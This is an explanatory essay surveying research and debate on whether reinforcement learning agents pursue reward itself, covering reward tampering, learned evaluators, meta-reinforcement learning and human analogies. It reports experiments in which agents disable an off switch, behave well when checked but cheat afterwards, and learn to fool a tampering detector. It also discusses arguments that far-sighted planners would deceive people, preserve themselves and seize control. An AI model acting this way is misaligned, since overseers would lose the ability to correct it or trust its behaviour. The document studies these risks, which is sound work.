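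How a current-reward-function agent behaves depends on what it expects of its future self. One version foresees that a corrected reward function would make it stop collecting rocks. That would be a loss by its current reward function, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. Pope thought an AI would want control of its reward button for the same reason. The other version plans as if it would follow its current reward function forever, whatever happens to that function. It neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. However, it also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

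These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world but not future reward functions. The result for the version that foresees changes also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Everitt and colleagues point out that these conditions can fail. For example, if others can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

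Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe current-reward-function optimization as fitting a model of the world and a model of reward to data, then training a policy only inside those models. Nothing the policy does during this imagined training can change the reward model that scores it. Dreamer works in almost the same way, but it is less protected because its policy also acts in the real world, and the usual setup retrains the reward predictor on whatever reward the agent receives there. The predictor stays fixed during each round of imagined training, but between rounds it can learn from rewards the agent has tampered with. Dreamer 4 avoids this problem by training on old recordings, as long as nobody adds the agent's own experience to the data.

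### Tampering with what the reward function sees

A fixed reward function can still receive false inputs. In a second grid, the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's view, and the agent can attach fake diamonds to that view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fakes and looking toward the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's remedy of computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped up a fake diamond knows it did so. A model trained to predict future observations predicts better if it tracks the real diamonds, because the fakes can come off later. If reward depends on the agent's belief about real diamonds, the agent gains nothing by taping up fakes.

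An agent's beliefs are hard to read because the way a network encodes them can change during training. A network might encode 90 percent confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training encode the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old encoding would then reward the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues accept that the remedy works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs accurately.

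Cohen objects that the remedy needs a known environment. When designers know how the environment works, they can specify which part of the agent's model stands for the diamonds. If the agent has to learn its model, they might use human ratings of whether the task was done to train the reward function to read the agent's beliefs. But those ratings would fit "a diamond is in the goal area" and "the raters will approve" equally well, which is the problem that Cohen and colleagues found with reward itself. The objection is strong when the reward function has to learn to read beliefs from feedback, but weaker if researchers can find the part of a learned model that stands for the diamonds by examining the model directly, since they would not need to know the whole environment in advance.

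### Search with a learned evaluator

Turner doubts that tree search makes AlphaZero a reward optimizer. The search relies on a learned evaluator, and the whole system might pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. He would accept that the system optimizes for reward if most of the optimization came from searching directly on the reward signal.

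AlphaZero is unlikely to be aiming at capturing pieces, because search corrects its evaluator's errors. If taking a queen leads to a forced checkmate against AlphaZero, enough search will find the checkmate and lower the average value of that capture. With unlimited search, every line would run to the end of the game, and the evaluator's errors would no longer affect the choice of move. Go programs of this type also give up territory when they are ahead, because they count only wins, not margins. But the search converges on the result of a simulated game played under the rules. It cannot simulate a win being entered in the computer's memory without a game, so more search would make AlphaZero a better player without making it a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. MuZero's search does not have access to the rules, so searching longer would find the plan that its own predictors rate most highly,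 even if they are wrong.

Steve Byrnes considers the gap between reward and evaluator dangerous. In *Reward Function Design*, he observes that planning ahead generally depends on a learned value function, which training shapes to approximate the reward. The two can differ in unfamiliar situations, and an agent that invents new plans will keep creating such situations. Normally, when a plan turns out badly, the agent learns to assign a lower value to similar plans. But if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or to edit the reward function, the correction comes too late.

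Closer agreement with the reward would not necessarily be safer. Byrnes thinks continued training tends to fit an agent's motives to the reward function too closely, so that the agent exploits every error in the function. His example is an agent that learns its reward depends on human feedback and kidnaps people's families to get good ratings. Stopping training early would leave the agent's motives less closely matched to the reward function, but its goals would then depend heavily on what it happened to have experienced so far. A planner with a learned value function can therefore pursue a goal that differs somewhat from its reward, but nothing ensures that this goal is a good one.

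### Agents that ignore interruptions

Planners also have to predict what they will do later, and they can be wrong if someone intervenes. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied how learning algorithms respond when the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. In their main environment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for honest completion is 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw adds 1 to either. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. One time in ten, the environment sends the agent to the place it didn't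 choose.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward implied by the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the behaviour shown in the table in all 100 of its training runs. A policy that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8, and three of the four algorithms averaged less than that.

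The way each algorithm estimates the future explains these results. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, which assumes that the best next action will go ahead. This expression doesn't include the supervisor's veto, so Q-learning never learns to plan around it. Virtual Sarsa similarly assumes that the next action its own policy would choose will go ahead. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually occurred, so it learns to avoid the real task, but it doesn't learn that its policy in the simulation triggers the veto. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by total reward, and they found the policy that behaves well during testing and cheats afterwards.

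In a second environment, a supervisor could stop the agent with an off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left it alone. Those two also drank whisky that made their later actions erratic, since they ignored this effect as well as the switch's. Langlois and Everitt conclude that many reinforcement learning algorithms systematically depart from reward maximization when someone modifies their actions.

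None of the four algorithms plans with a world model. Whether a planner ignores an off switch depends on how it predicts the effects of interruption. If it predicts outcomes as though every action it chooses will be carried out, it has no reason to disable the switch. A planner with a world model trained on real experience could instead learn that pressing the switch leaves the robot motionless. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning also takes modifications to its actions into account when they appear as part of the environment's behavior.

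### Rewards that an agent can pick up and move

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world with no protected channel for reward. The reward is the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reward, and moving the other corrupts every later one. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first.

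Uesato and colleagues compared several agents on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed reward ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with reward in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
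| Approval, Q-learning version | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning version | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy-gradient version | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy-gradient version | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent learned to go to the blocks and carry them off, ignoring the apples. The 6 percent in the first row is a useful baseline, because an agent can knock a block by accident. The penalty relied on a neural network trained to recognize tampering. The network detected nearly all the tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against the network learned to turn between the blocks and nudge each one a little at a time, and escaped detection in 46 percent of episodes.

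The approval agents received a score for how good each action was in the long run, so they needed to maximize only the next score. This myopia cut tampering considerably, but the agents still picked up a block when their route for gathering apples took them past one. Decoupled approval adds a second safeguard. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for a score on the other. If moving a block adds 100 to every score, the bonus goes to whichever action the agent asked about. On average it favours no action, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias REINFORCE. The proof assumes that tampering changes all scores equally, so it fails if an action raises only its own score. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings.

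Tampering can also interfere with the task more than maximizing reward requires. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies rewards with an upper limit, modelled on bodily needs. In a case where the optimal policy was computed, it tampered once or twice and still reached the goal within 13 steps. Trained agents did much worse. All 80 runs in the pooled comparison tampered, and in two settings only 1 of 20 and 0 of 20 agents solved the task, while all 20 solved it in each matching setting without the option to tamper.

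These experiments show that agents easily learn to tamper when they are able to and it earns them a high reward. The REALab agents did not search through a model of the world, and they had to move the blocks before they could learn that doing so increased their reward. The experiments therefore don't show whether a planner would work this out in advance. The penalty experiment should still worry a planner's designers, because planning would presumably make it easier to find ways of tampering that a detector misses.

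### The chess player and the household robot

AlphaZero fails Assumption 3, about inductive bias, even more completely than Cohen's chess agent does. It simulates only a board, the pieces and a few facts such as whose turn it is. No sequence of simulated moves changes the memory cell that records the result, so the proximal model in effect has a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so AlphaZero can keep improving at chess indefinitely without ever modelling the computer it runs on.

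This prevents AlphaZero from planning to tamper, but not from learning to do so by accident. Suppose a bug recorded a win for any player who promoted a pawn to a bishop. Random exploration would produce a few such promotions, and these games would train the value function to rate the resulting positions as wins. AlphaZero would then start promoting pawns to bishops without any concept of a bug. Everitt and colleagues mention a real flaw of this kind in some versions of Super Mario, where a particular sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. A capable agent could use it to set its own score.

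A household robot, by contrast, might plan with a broad model of the real world, learned from large amounts of video, that includes cameras, computers and people who press buttons. It could then predict how a piece of paper would change a camera image without ever having tried it. The proximal model would need little extra information, so the robot may well meet Assumption 3. Whether it uses the paper depends on how it scores the future. If it maximizes the reward it expects the training process to issue, it has a reason to use the paper. If it applies a fixed rule to the state of the house, it can predict the paper's effect perfectly and still have no reason to use it.

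The four questions therefore have different answers for different planners.

| Planner | Chooses by long-run consequences? | Receives goal-information while acting? | Takes the proximal model seriously? | Would choose reward without the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes, within the game | Only the board | No | No |
| MuZero playing video games | Yes, over a limited horizon | Only what is on the screen, such as a score | Probably not | Only if training happened to teach it |
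| Dreamer playing video games | Mostly during training | Only what is on the screen | Probably not | Only if training happened to teach it |
| Robot that maximizes the reward it expects | Yes | Yes, if it observes its reward | Probably | Yes, if it can secure the reward |
| Robot with a fixed rule for the state of the house | Yes | Not needed | It predicts tampering correctly | No |

Existing planners also look only a short way ahead. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives it a horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds at Minecraft's 20 steps per second. That is long enough to make tampering with a nearby camera worthwhile, but far too short for building the fortress in Cohen's argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers planners with no such limit. It argues that the prospect of tampering later would give them a strong reason to preserve themselves and deceive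 people now, and that they might pursue ordinary reward before a takeover only to avoid suspicion. Good behaviour in training would then be little evidence of how the robot that maximizes expected reward would behave later. The robot with a fixed rule is dangerous if the rule is wrong and the robot protects it from correction.

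## Agents that must read their reward to learn a new task

A policy trained by REINFORCE does not need to observe its reward, and a policy without memory stops learning once developers freeze its weights. This is a serious limitation for an agent that must find out its task after training. Designers can remove this limitation by giving the policy a memory and including each reward in its observations. Such a policy could learn from the paper test even with fixed weights, because it would remember the reward that followed. Cohen's main reply to Turner is that broadly competent agents will have to learn from reward in this way.

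### The video-game argument

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen discusses tasks that an agent can do well only by observing its reward to learn what produces it. He had asked his critics whether every successful policy for such a task must consider several models of where reward comes from and then choose actions to maximize predicted reward. When they said no, he offered his example of an agent that gets 50 plays of each new video game as a case where the answer had to be yes. His final point was that pursuing success as the score defines it is already optimizing reward. He got no answer to this, and wrote that he couldn't think of a valid one himself.

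On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen advised people to "taboo" the word "reward" and speak of goal-information instead. In an unfamiliar game, that information has to include the score. His example is an agent playing Mario that watches the score at the bottom of the screen. If the agent is convinced that it should maximize the score, it will probably try to interfere with its own view of the score. A more open-minded agent would consider whether the score itself matters or only the events that normally raise it, and would test the two ideas against each other.

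Cohen also expects such an agent to try the same strategy outside games and find that it works there too. Whether the agent would do this depends on what it has learned to do with its score. This is easier to examine in a much simpler game.

### Two arms whose payoffs swap

The writer Gwern Branwen used such a game to argue that Turner's conclusion can fail even for the policy-gradient methods his essay is about. In the example, which Branwen credits to Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, REINFORCE trains a network with no inputs to choose between two slot-machine arms. The network learns to choose the left arm because it gives more reward. Training then stops and the rewards swap, but the network keeps choosing left forever, and even if training resumed, it would unlearn the habit slowly.

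A second network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next. It receives its past choices and rewards as inputs, and it trains on many runs in which the payoffs sometimes swap. After a few failures in a row, it changes arms even though its weights stay the same.

Some invented numbers show how few failures it needs. Suppose the better arm pays 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and the odds that a swap has just happened are 1 to 999. A failure on the left arm has a probability of 0.9 if the payoffs have swapped and 0.1 if they haven't, so each failure multiplies the odds by 9. After $n$ failures in a row, the odds of a swap are

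$$\frac{1}{999} \times 9^n$$

| Failures in a row | Odds of a swap | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 percent |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.9 percent |
| 2 | 0.08 | 7.5 percent |
| 3 | 0.73 | 42 percent |
| 4 | 6.6 | 87 percent |

If there are no successes, the fourth failure makes the right arm the better choice. Each success divides the odds by 9, which cancels one failure, so the network needs four more failures than successes. This takes five plays on average after a swap. If no second swap follows, the network collects about 86 rewards in the 100 plays after the swap, compared with about 10 for the network without inputs.

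Branwen's example doesn't quite establish his conclusion that REINFORCE has produced a model-based algorithm whose target is reward. A rule that changes arms once failures outnumber successes by four would switch at the same moment, without a model of the arms or any prediction of reward. Branwen notes that a designer could replace the trained network with a rule of this sort that needs little computation. The rule is also a counterexample to Cohen's claim that every successful policy must consider models of where reward comes from. But it works only because the two arms are so simple, and it would be useless in a series of unfamiliar video games. Cohen's claim becomes more plausible as the tasks become more varied.

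### Networks that learn how to learn

Researchers have trained many networks like Branwen's second one, using a method called meta-reinforcement learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes two kinds of learning in these networks. The training algorithm slowly adjusts the weights across many tasks, while the network adapts quickly to each new task through its internal activity. Nobody has to program the network to explore, because if training maximizes total reward over several attempts at the same task, the network does best by exploring early.

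In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network its past actions and rewards, and kept its internal state across repeated attempts at a task. They compared the network with algorithms that experts had designed for such tasks.

| Task | Reward from random choices | Best expert-designed algorithm | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 plays | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 50 arms, 500 plays | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
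| Random ten-state environments, 10 attempts | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random ten-state environments, 100 attempts | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

The network did best when it had little time to learn. On the hardest bandit problem, the same network matched the best algorithm when the researchers trained it to copy that algorithm's choices, so the limit was the training method and not the network. In small mazes, it took an average of 52 steps to find a target on its first attempt and 39 on its second, though it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

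In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested how much their network's performance depended on receiving the reward as an input. They trained the network on 20,000 two-armed bandit problems of 100 plays each, then fixed its weights and tested it on new problems. It beat two standard algorithms, though not the optimal one. Without the reward input, it performed at chance.

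In another of their tasks, one arm gives a reward of 5 and nine arms give 1. An eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the arm that gives 5. For example, a reward of 0.2 means it is the second arm. The agent has five plays. The trained network plays the informative arm once and the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other ten arms one by one, and staying with the best if it turned up, would average 11. Any other arm would give more on average on the first play, so the network chooses the informative arm for the information. It gives up reward to learn how to get more, as a rational agent should under Cohen's Assumption 2.

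Wang and colleagues also found signs of planning. In their two-step task, the agent first chooses between two options, A and B. Each usually leads to a different place, but a quarter of the time it leads to the other option's usual place. One place gives a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Suppose the agent chooses A, ends up in the place B usually leads to, and gets a reward. An agent acting on simple habit would choose A again. An agent that uses what it knows about where each option leads would choose B, because B is more likely to return it to the place where it was just rewarded. The network behaved like the second agent, although it was trained with a model-free algorithm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern has other possible explanations, but the result makes it unsafe to infer that a trained policy cannot plan just because the training method was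 model-free.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the largest of these experiments, in which DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Objects can turn into other objects under certain conditions, and the rules are often hidden. AdA tries combinations, remembers which worked, and then repeats those more efficiently. With its weights fixed, it improved over repeated attempts on more than 80 percent of 1,000 test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

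AdA sees its previous reward, but it also receives a coded description of its goal, so it has to discover how to reach the goal but not what the goal is. This is a problem for Cohen's argument, because AdA can handle a huge range of unfamiliar tasks without learning its goal from its score. Cohen could reasonably answer that the description is itself information about the goal, which an agent might alter, and that most real-world jobs don't come with an exact description. Both answers support the claim that a versatile agent needs some source of information about its goal, which is weaker than the claim that it needs to learn its goal from reward.

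### Rewards in a language model's context

A language model can adapt to the text in its current input without any change to its weights. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model its previous attempts at a problem, each followed by a number labelled as a reward, and asked it to try again. One problem was the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90 percent of the puzzles within 50 attempts, compared with 49 percent when it made independent attempts and the researchers picked the best. In another test, a model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. It kept improving over 200 attempts, while other methods soon stopped improving.

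However, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that models can improve in this way while making little use of the rewards. They gave a model its earlier attempts at programming problems and text-based science tasks, with the true rewards, reversed rewards, random rewards or none. It improved almost equally in all four conditions. They then compared six models on programming problems, using the same past attempts in each condition. Seeing past attempts helped in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, but the true rewards helped more than both the random and the reversed ones in only 14. This count probably understates the effect of reward, because ties counted against it. In a closer study of one model, showing it an attempt made it more likely to repeat that attempt, and the attached reward changed this effect by at most about 14 percent.

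The two results may partly reflect the choice of models. Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-range models, none of them trained to learn from rewards in context, so stronger models might rely more on the reward values. Performance did drop when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero. Still, a model that improves after seeing its rewards may mostly be imitating its earlier attempts.

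Models that do use the reward numbers can use them in odd ways. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that models explored less when the options had informative names, which helped when the names were accurate and did serious harm when they were misleading. Models also explored much more with negative rewards than with equivalent positive ones, whereas an agent that cared only about maximizing reward would not change its behavior because every reward had shifted by the same amount. The study had few repetitions.

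Developers can also train language models for this kind of learning. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a method that trains an agent across several attempts at a task. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it improved results by 11 percent on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 percent on Minesweeper and 19 percent on a simulated shopping site. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use only the reward from the final attempt as the training objective. A high score on an earlier attempt doesn't count toward that objective, but it can help the agent do better on the final attempt, so this training directly teaches the agent to use its score as evidence.

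### Evidence about the task and desire for the score

An agent can use a score as evidence of what its task is without preferring the score to the task. A household robot might depend entirely on ratings from its owners to learn where each family keeps its toys, and still not want a high rating for an untidy room.

Bandit experiments can't show whether an agent prefers reward to the task itself. Turner's test for this, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. A bandit experiment can't offer that choice, because choosing an arm has no purpose apart from the reward. Most video games have the same limitation, because the score defines success.

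This also weakens Cohen's claim that an agent would find its strategy effective outside the games. Suppose the robot discovers that it can raise its rating by typing in a rating itself. It would regard this as effective only if it already wanted the rating more than a tidy room. Discovering this can't give it that goal, though further training could if the false ratings reached the training algorithm.

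The habits that networks learn in training can also be narrow. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of arms with linked payoffs, so that a good left arm meant a bad right one. These networks did worse than others when the payoffs were independent, because they had learned to rely on the link. Similarly, an agent trained only on games where it couldn't change the score might never consider changing it. But this is weak protection in an agent that knows what computers are. Some of the networks also coped well with linked payoffs outside the range they had trained on, so learned habits do generalize to some extent.

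### The copy and the training signal

The reward that an agent sees may also differ from the reward that trains it. In Wang and colleagues' design, the environment sends the same number to the network's input, where the agent can read it, and to the training algorithm, which uses it to change the network's weights.

Suppose one of two arms pays 90 percent of the time and the other pays 10 percent, and the better arm is chosen at random in each run. If an agent could tamper during training, the results would depend on where it tampered.

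| What the agent alters | Reward the agent sees | Average reward the training algorithm receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accurate | Nearly 0.9 |
| Only the copy, fixing it at 1 | Always 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the training signal, fixing it at 1 | Accurate | 1 |
| The source of both, fixing it at 1 | Always 1 | 1 |

An agent that fixes its own copy of the reward at 1 can no longer tell which arm is better, so it earns less in training. If agents could tamper with their reward, training would discourage this kind of tampering, but it would reinforce tampering with the source of the reward or with the training signal alone. In ordinary training, agents can't do any of these things. The copy, the training signal and success at the task always agree, so a policy that pursues any one of them earns the same reward. Which one the agent learns to pursue depends on inductive bias, as with the magic box.

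After deployment, an agent can go on reading its copy of the reward even if there is no training signal left. In the Game of 24, the number in the context was GPT-4.1's own estimate, on a scale from 0 to 3, of how likely each step was to lead to 24. It was not the signal that had trained GPT-4.1, and it was not a check of the answer. A model that pursued this number for its own sake would be like the chatbot that pursues praise it was never trained on. If the model wanted to solve the puzzle, it would instead need the number to stay accurate.

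### An experiment to separate the score from the task

Researchers could test whether agents prefer the score or the task by giving them a choice between the two. They would first train agents on thousands of small games in which the player has to collect one kind of object and must work out from the score which kind it is. A display inside the game world shows the score, while a separate training signal counts only correct objects. In some games, a fault adds points to the display at random while a warning light is on, and the agent can neither cause nor prevent the fault. Agents that want points on the display and agents that want the right objects would both learn to ignore these added points when deciding what to collect, so training would not favour either kind of agent.

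The researchers would then freeze the weights and introduce a lever that causes the fault. Once an agent had learned which objects to collect and what the lever did, it would choose between a room with the lever and no objects and a room with the objects and a blank display. This is Turner's choice, with the displayed score in place of the training reward.

The first few pulls of the lever would mean little, because the agent might be curious or might think that pulling levers was the task. The warning light helps rule out the second explanation, since the agent has learned that points mean nothing while it is on. A dummy lever that turns on the light without adding points would help rule out curiosity. The important result is which room the agent keeps choosing after many plays. The display must never go blank during training. If it did, an agent that wanted only displayed points would stop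 collecting objects, and training would select against it. Blanking the display would therefore spoil the experiment, but it might be a useful way to discourage agents from pursuing displayed points.

A second version could test whether the agent is interested in the training signal by giving it a lever that changes that signal but not the display. The agent would need to know that the signal existed, so this version would suit a language model, which can read a description of the signal.

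Cohen's argument implies that capable, far-sighted agents will settle in the room with the lever. If Turner is right, most will go back to the objects. One result from small agents would not show who is right, since they might ignore the lever only because they don't understand it. Testing whether the preference for the lever grows as agents become more capable would be more informative.

### The four questions for agents that read their reward

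Some of these agents appear to choose actions by their consequences. The network that gives up reward for information and the one that uses the layout of the two-step task both behave as a planner would, though a learned rule could produce the same behaviour. These agents also don't look very far ahead. AdA trained on at most six attempts per task, each lasting up to 40 seconds, and its memory resets after the last attempt. It therefore has at most four minutes per task, which is enough time for a paper test but not for building a fortress.

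These agents receive goal-information while acting, and Wang and colleagues' networks could not learn a new task without it. This is the clearest difference from the CoinRun agent, which could neither observe nor remember its reward.

Whether these agents take the proximal model seriously depends on what they know. A network that has only chosen between bandit arms has no concept of a display or a wire. A language model that learns from scores in its context could understand both, and could test whether the score depends on the task or on the number on the screen.

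We don't yet know whether agents that must read their reward to learn a new task would choose to get reward without doing the task. Meta-reinforcement learning shows that policy-gradient training can produce agents that keep learning from reward after their weights are fixed, so Turner can't rule out the kind of agent Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe by pointing to the training method. But the same training would also produce an agent that reads its reward only to learn what the task is.

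## Humans and evolution as evidence

People learn from reward all their lives, and many know that drugs or electrodes could supply it directly, but few devote themselves to getting it that way. Turner takes this as evidence that an agent can learn by reinforcement without coming to pursue reinforcement. He also points to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it. Cohen responds differently to the first comparison, which is about learning within one lifetime, and the second, which is about selection over many generations.

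### Reinforcement within a lifetime

Turner and Quintin Pope developed the first comparison into shard theory, an account of how human values form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. This creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. The person comes to care about the friend and may never think about the reward centre.

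Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. Like the trash robot, someone who cares about dogs can foresee that constant artificial reward would change what they care about. But he also thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without eating it than eat the pizza and feel no pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, that is the choice a reward optimizer would make. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signal, but doubts that they are the same.

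The comparison works only if people's goals come from reinforcement. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out random and that genes supply only crude reward circuitry. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen objects that this makes humans pure reinforcement learners, which he considers plainly false. If genes specify some goals directly, it is no surprise that people don't pursue reward at all costs, and their behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that learns its goals only from reward.

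### Whether genes can specify a goal

Turner argues that genes cannot easily do this. Suppose engineers want to make an AI value trees by having it count the trees in its learned model of the world. Before training, they can't know which part of the network will represent trees, so they can't write the program that counts them. The same problem applies to genes and a concept such as death. The concept forms during a person's life, probably at no predictable place in the brain, so genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Genes can use raw sensory input, because the nerves from the eye are in a predictable place. Turner accepts that genes could connect a detector for cute faces to those nerves and have it trigger reward.

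Turner argues against the idea that each concept forms in roughly the same place in everyone, because brain areas develop very differently in people blind from birth. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would be wired to the wrong place in blind people, so it can't explain why they care about others. In 2022, his estimates of the chance that genes can access several such mental events ranged from 3 to 8 percent. He raised this to 30 percent in 2024 because of gradient routing, a method that confines some of what a network learns to a chosen part of it.

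Cohen replies with two examples, sexual attraction and snakes. People feel attracted to others before they have had sex or even been touched romantically, so he thinks the desire for that contact cannot be a generalization from past rewards. He admits he can't say how genes find the concept of the opposite sex in the brain, but thinks anyone who observes people can see that genes do this.

The snake example is weak, because a detector that works on raw vision could pick out a long, winding shape, and Turner's argument allows for such detectors. Attraction is harder to explain this way, because a visual detector could make certain bodies rewarding to look at but would not alone create a desire for a kind of touch the person has never felt. However, teenagers have heard a lot about such touch from other people. Behaviour that looks innate can also develop from earlier activity, and Turner cites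 the psychologist Lehrman on newborn chicks, whose pecking develops from movements they make inside the egg.

Even if innate drives are real, they could account for only a small part of what people want. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, guesses that describing the brain's innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult desires would take millions or billions. Cohen's examples therefore count against the claim that all human goals come from reinforcement, but not against the claim that most do. A stamp collector's refusal of an electrode would still support Turner's view, unless something innate explains the refusal. Cohen suspects that people have instincts that cancel the appeal of "dopamine cheat codes", and notes that people who are already full find it gross and pointless to chew food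 and spit it out. He offers no direct evidence for such instincts, but they would make evolutionary sense, since an ancestor who preferred artificial pleasure to food would have left few descendants.

If Cohen is right about innate drives, a goal can somehow be attached to a learned concept without being taught through reward. That would be encouraging for designs like Hibbard's, in which the designers pick out what they value in the agent's learned model. But evolution had a very long time to produce a method for this, and nobody yet knows what it is.

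### Pursuing reward badly

Seth Herd, whose neuroscience research focused largely on dopamine, thinks people do pursue reward but are bad at it. In his view, people make important decisions by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how rewarding each one seems. He uses this to explain why most people say they would refuse to enter the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that replaces a person's life with a simulation full of wonderful experiences. Suppose someone imagines their family's grief, which they rate −10, and one delightful afternoon in the machine, which they rate +5. The average is −2.5, so they refuse, although a full count would include thousands of such afternoons.

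Herd expects more rational people to pursue reward more accurately, and capable artificial planners to do so more accurately still. Another commenter objected that some very rational people reject reward whenever it conflicts with what they value most. Herd says he isn't sure how anyone could test his view. A partial test would be to tell people that a perfect double will take their place, so their family never notices. Many should then accept if the vivid thought of their family's grief was putting them off, but they should still refuse if they want to be with their family.

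Herd's account is closer to Turner's than it first appears. A person who judges plans by how rewarding they seem relies on a learned prediction of reward, much as MuZero does, and that prediction can be wrong about a machine nobody has tried. Thinking harder would bring the person closer to maximizing reward only if it made the prediction more accurate.

### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Cohen and his critics have argued about why people don't maximize "hits of dopamine". But dopamine is probably not the brain's equivalent of the reward in Murphy's equations. As Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation*, explain, dopamine neurons fire in brief bursts when something unexpected happens that the animal needs to learn about. The traditional interpretation is that a burst signals a reward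 prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the total future reward the animal expects from a situation. Suppose a drink is worth 1. The first, unexpected drink produces an error of 1. Once a light reliably precedes the drink, the drink produces an error of 0, and a missing drink produces an error of −1. Like $r - b$ in REINFORCE, the error sets how much the learner changes. An animal that tried to maximize these errors would have to keep surprising itself, so the fact that people don't chase dopamine bursts is little evidence about whether they pursue reward.

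Millard and colleagues tested whether rats want the teaching signal itself. They modified the rats' dopamine neurons so that light made them fire. Six rats received one-second stimulation at 20 pulses per second, close to the natural rate, and five received it at 50, which is faster than natural. Each rat could press one lever for stimulation and another for sugar pellets. Both groups pressed for stimulation when every press delivered it. When the number of presses required rose to an average of five and then ten, the 20-pulse group kept working for sugar but largely gave up on stimulation, while the 50-pulse group worked hard for both.

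The slower stimulation could still cause learning. In another experiment, nine rats already knew that food followed a light, so they would ordinarily have learned nothing from a sound added to the light. When the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons at 20 pulses per second as the food arrived, the rats learned to associate the sound with that particular food.

This experiment supports Turner more than the other animal experiments do. At close to its natural rate, the signal changed what the rats learned, but they would do little work to get it. However, the groups were small, and the stimulation imitated a prediction error rather than reward. The faster stimulation gives Cohen some support, because an agent that tampers with a signal need not keep it within its natural range.

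### Rats that stimulate their own brains

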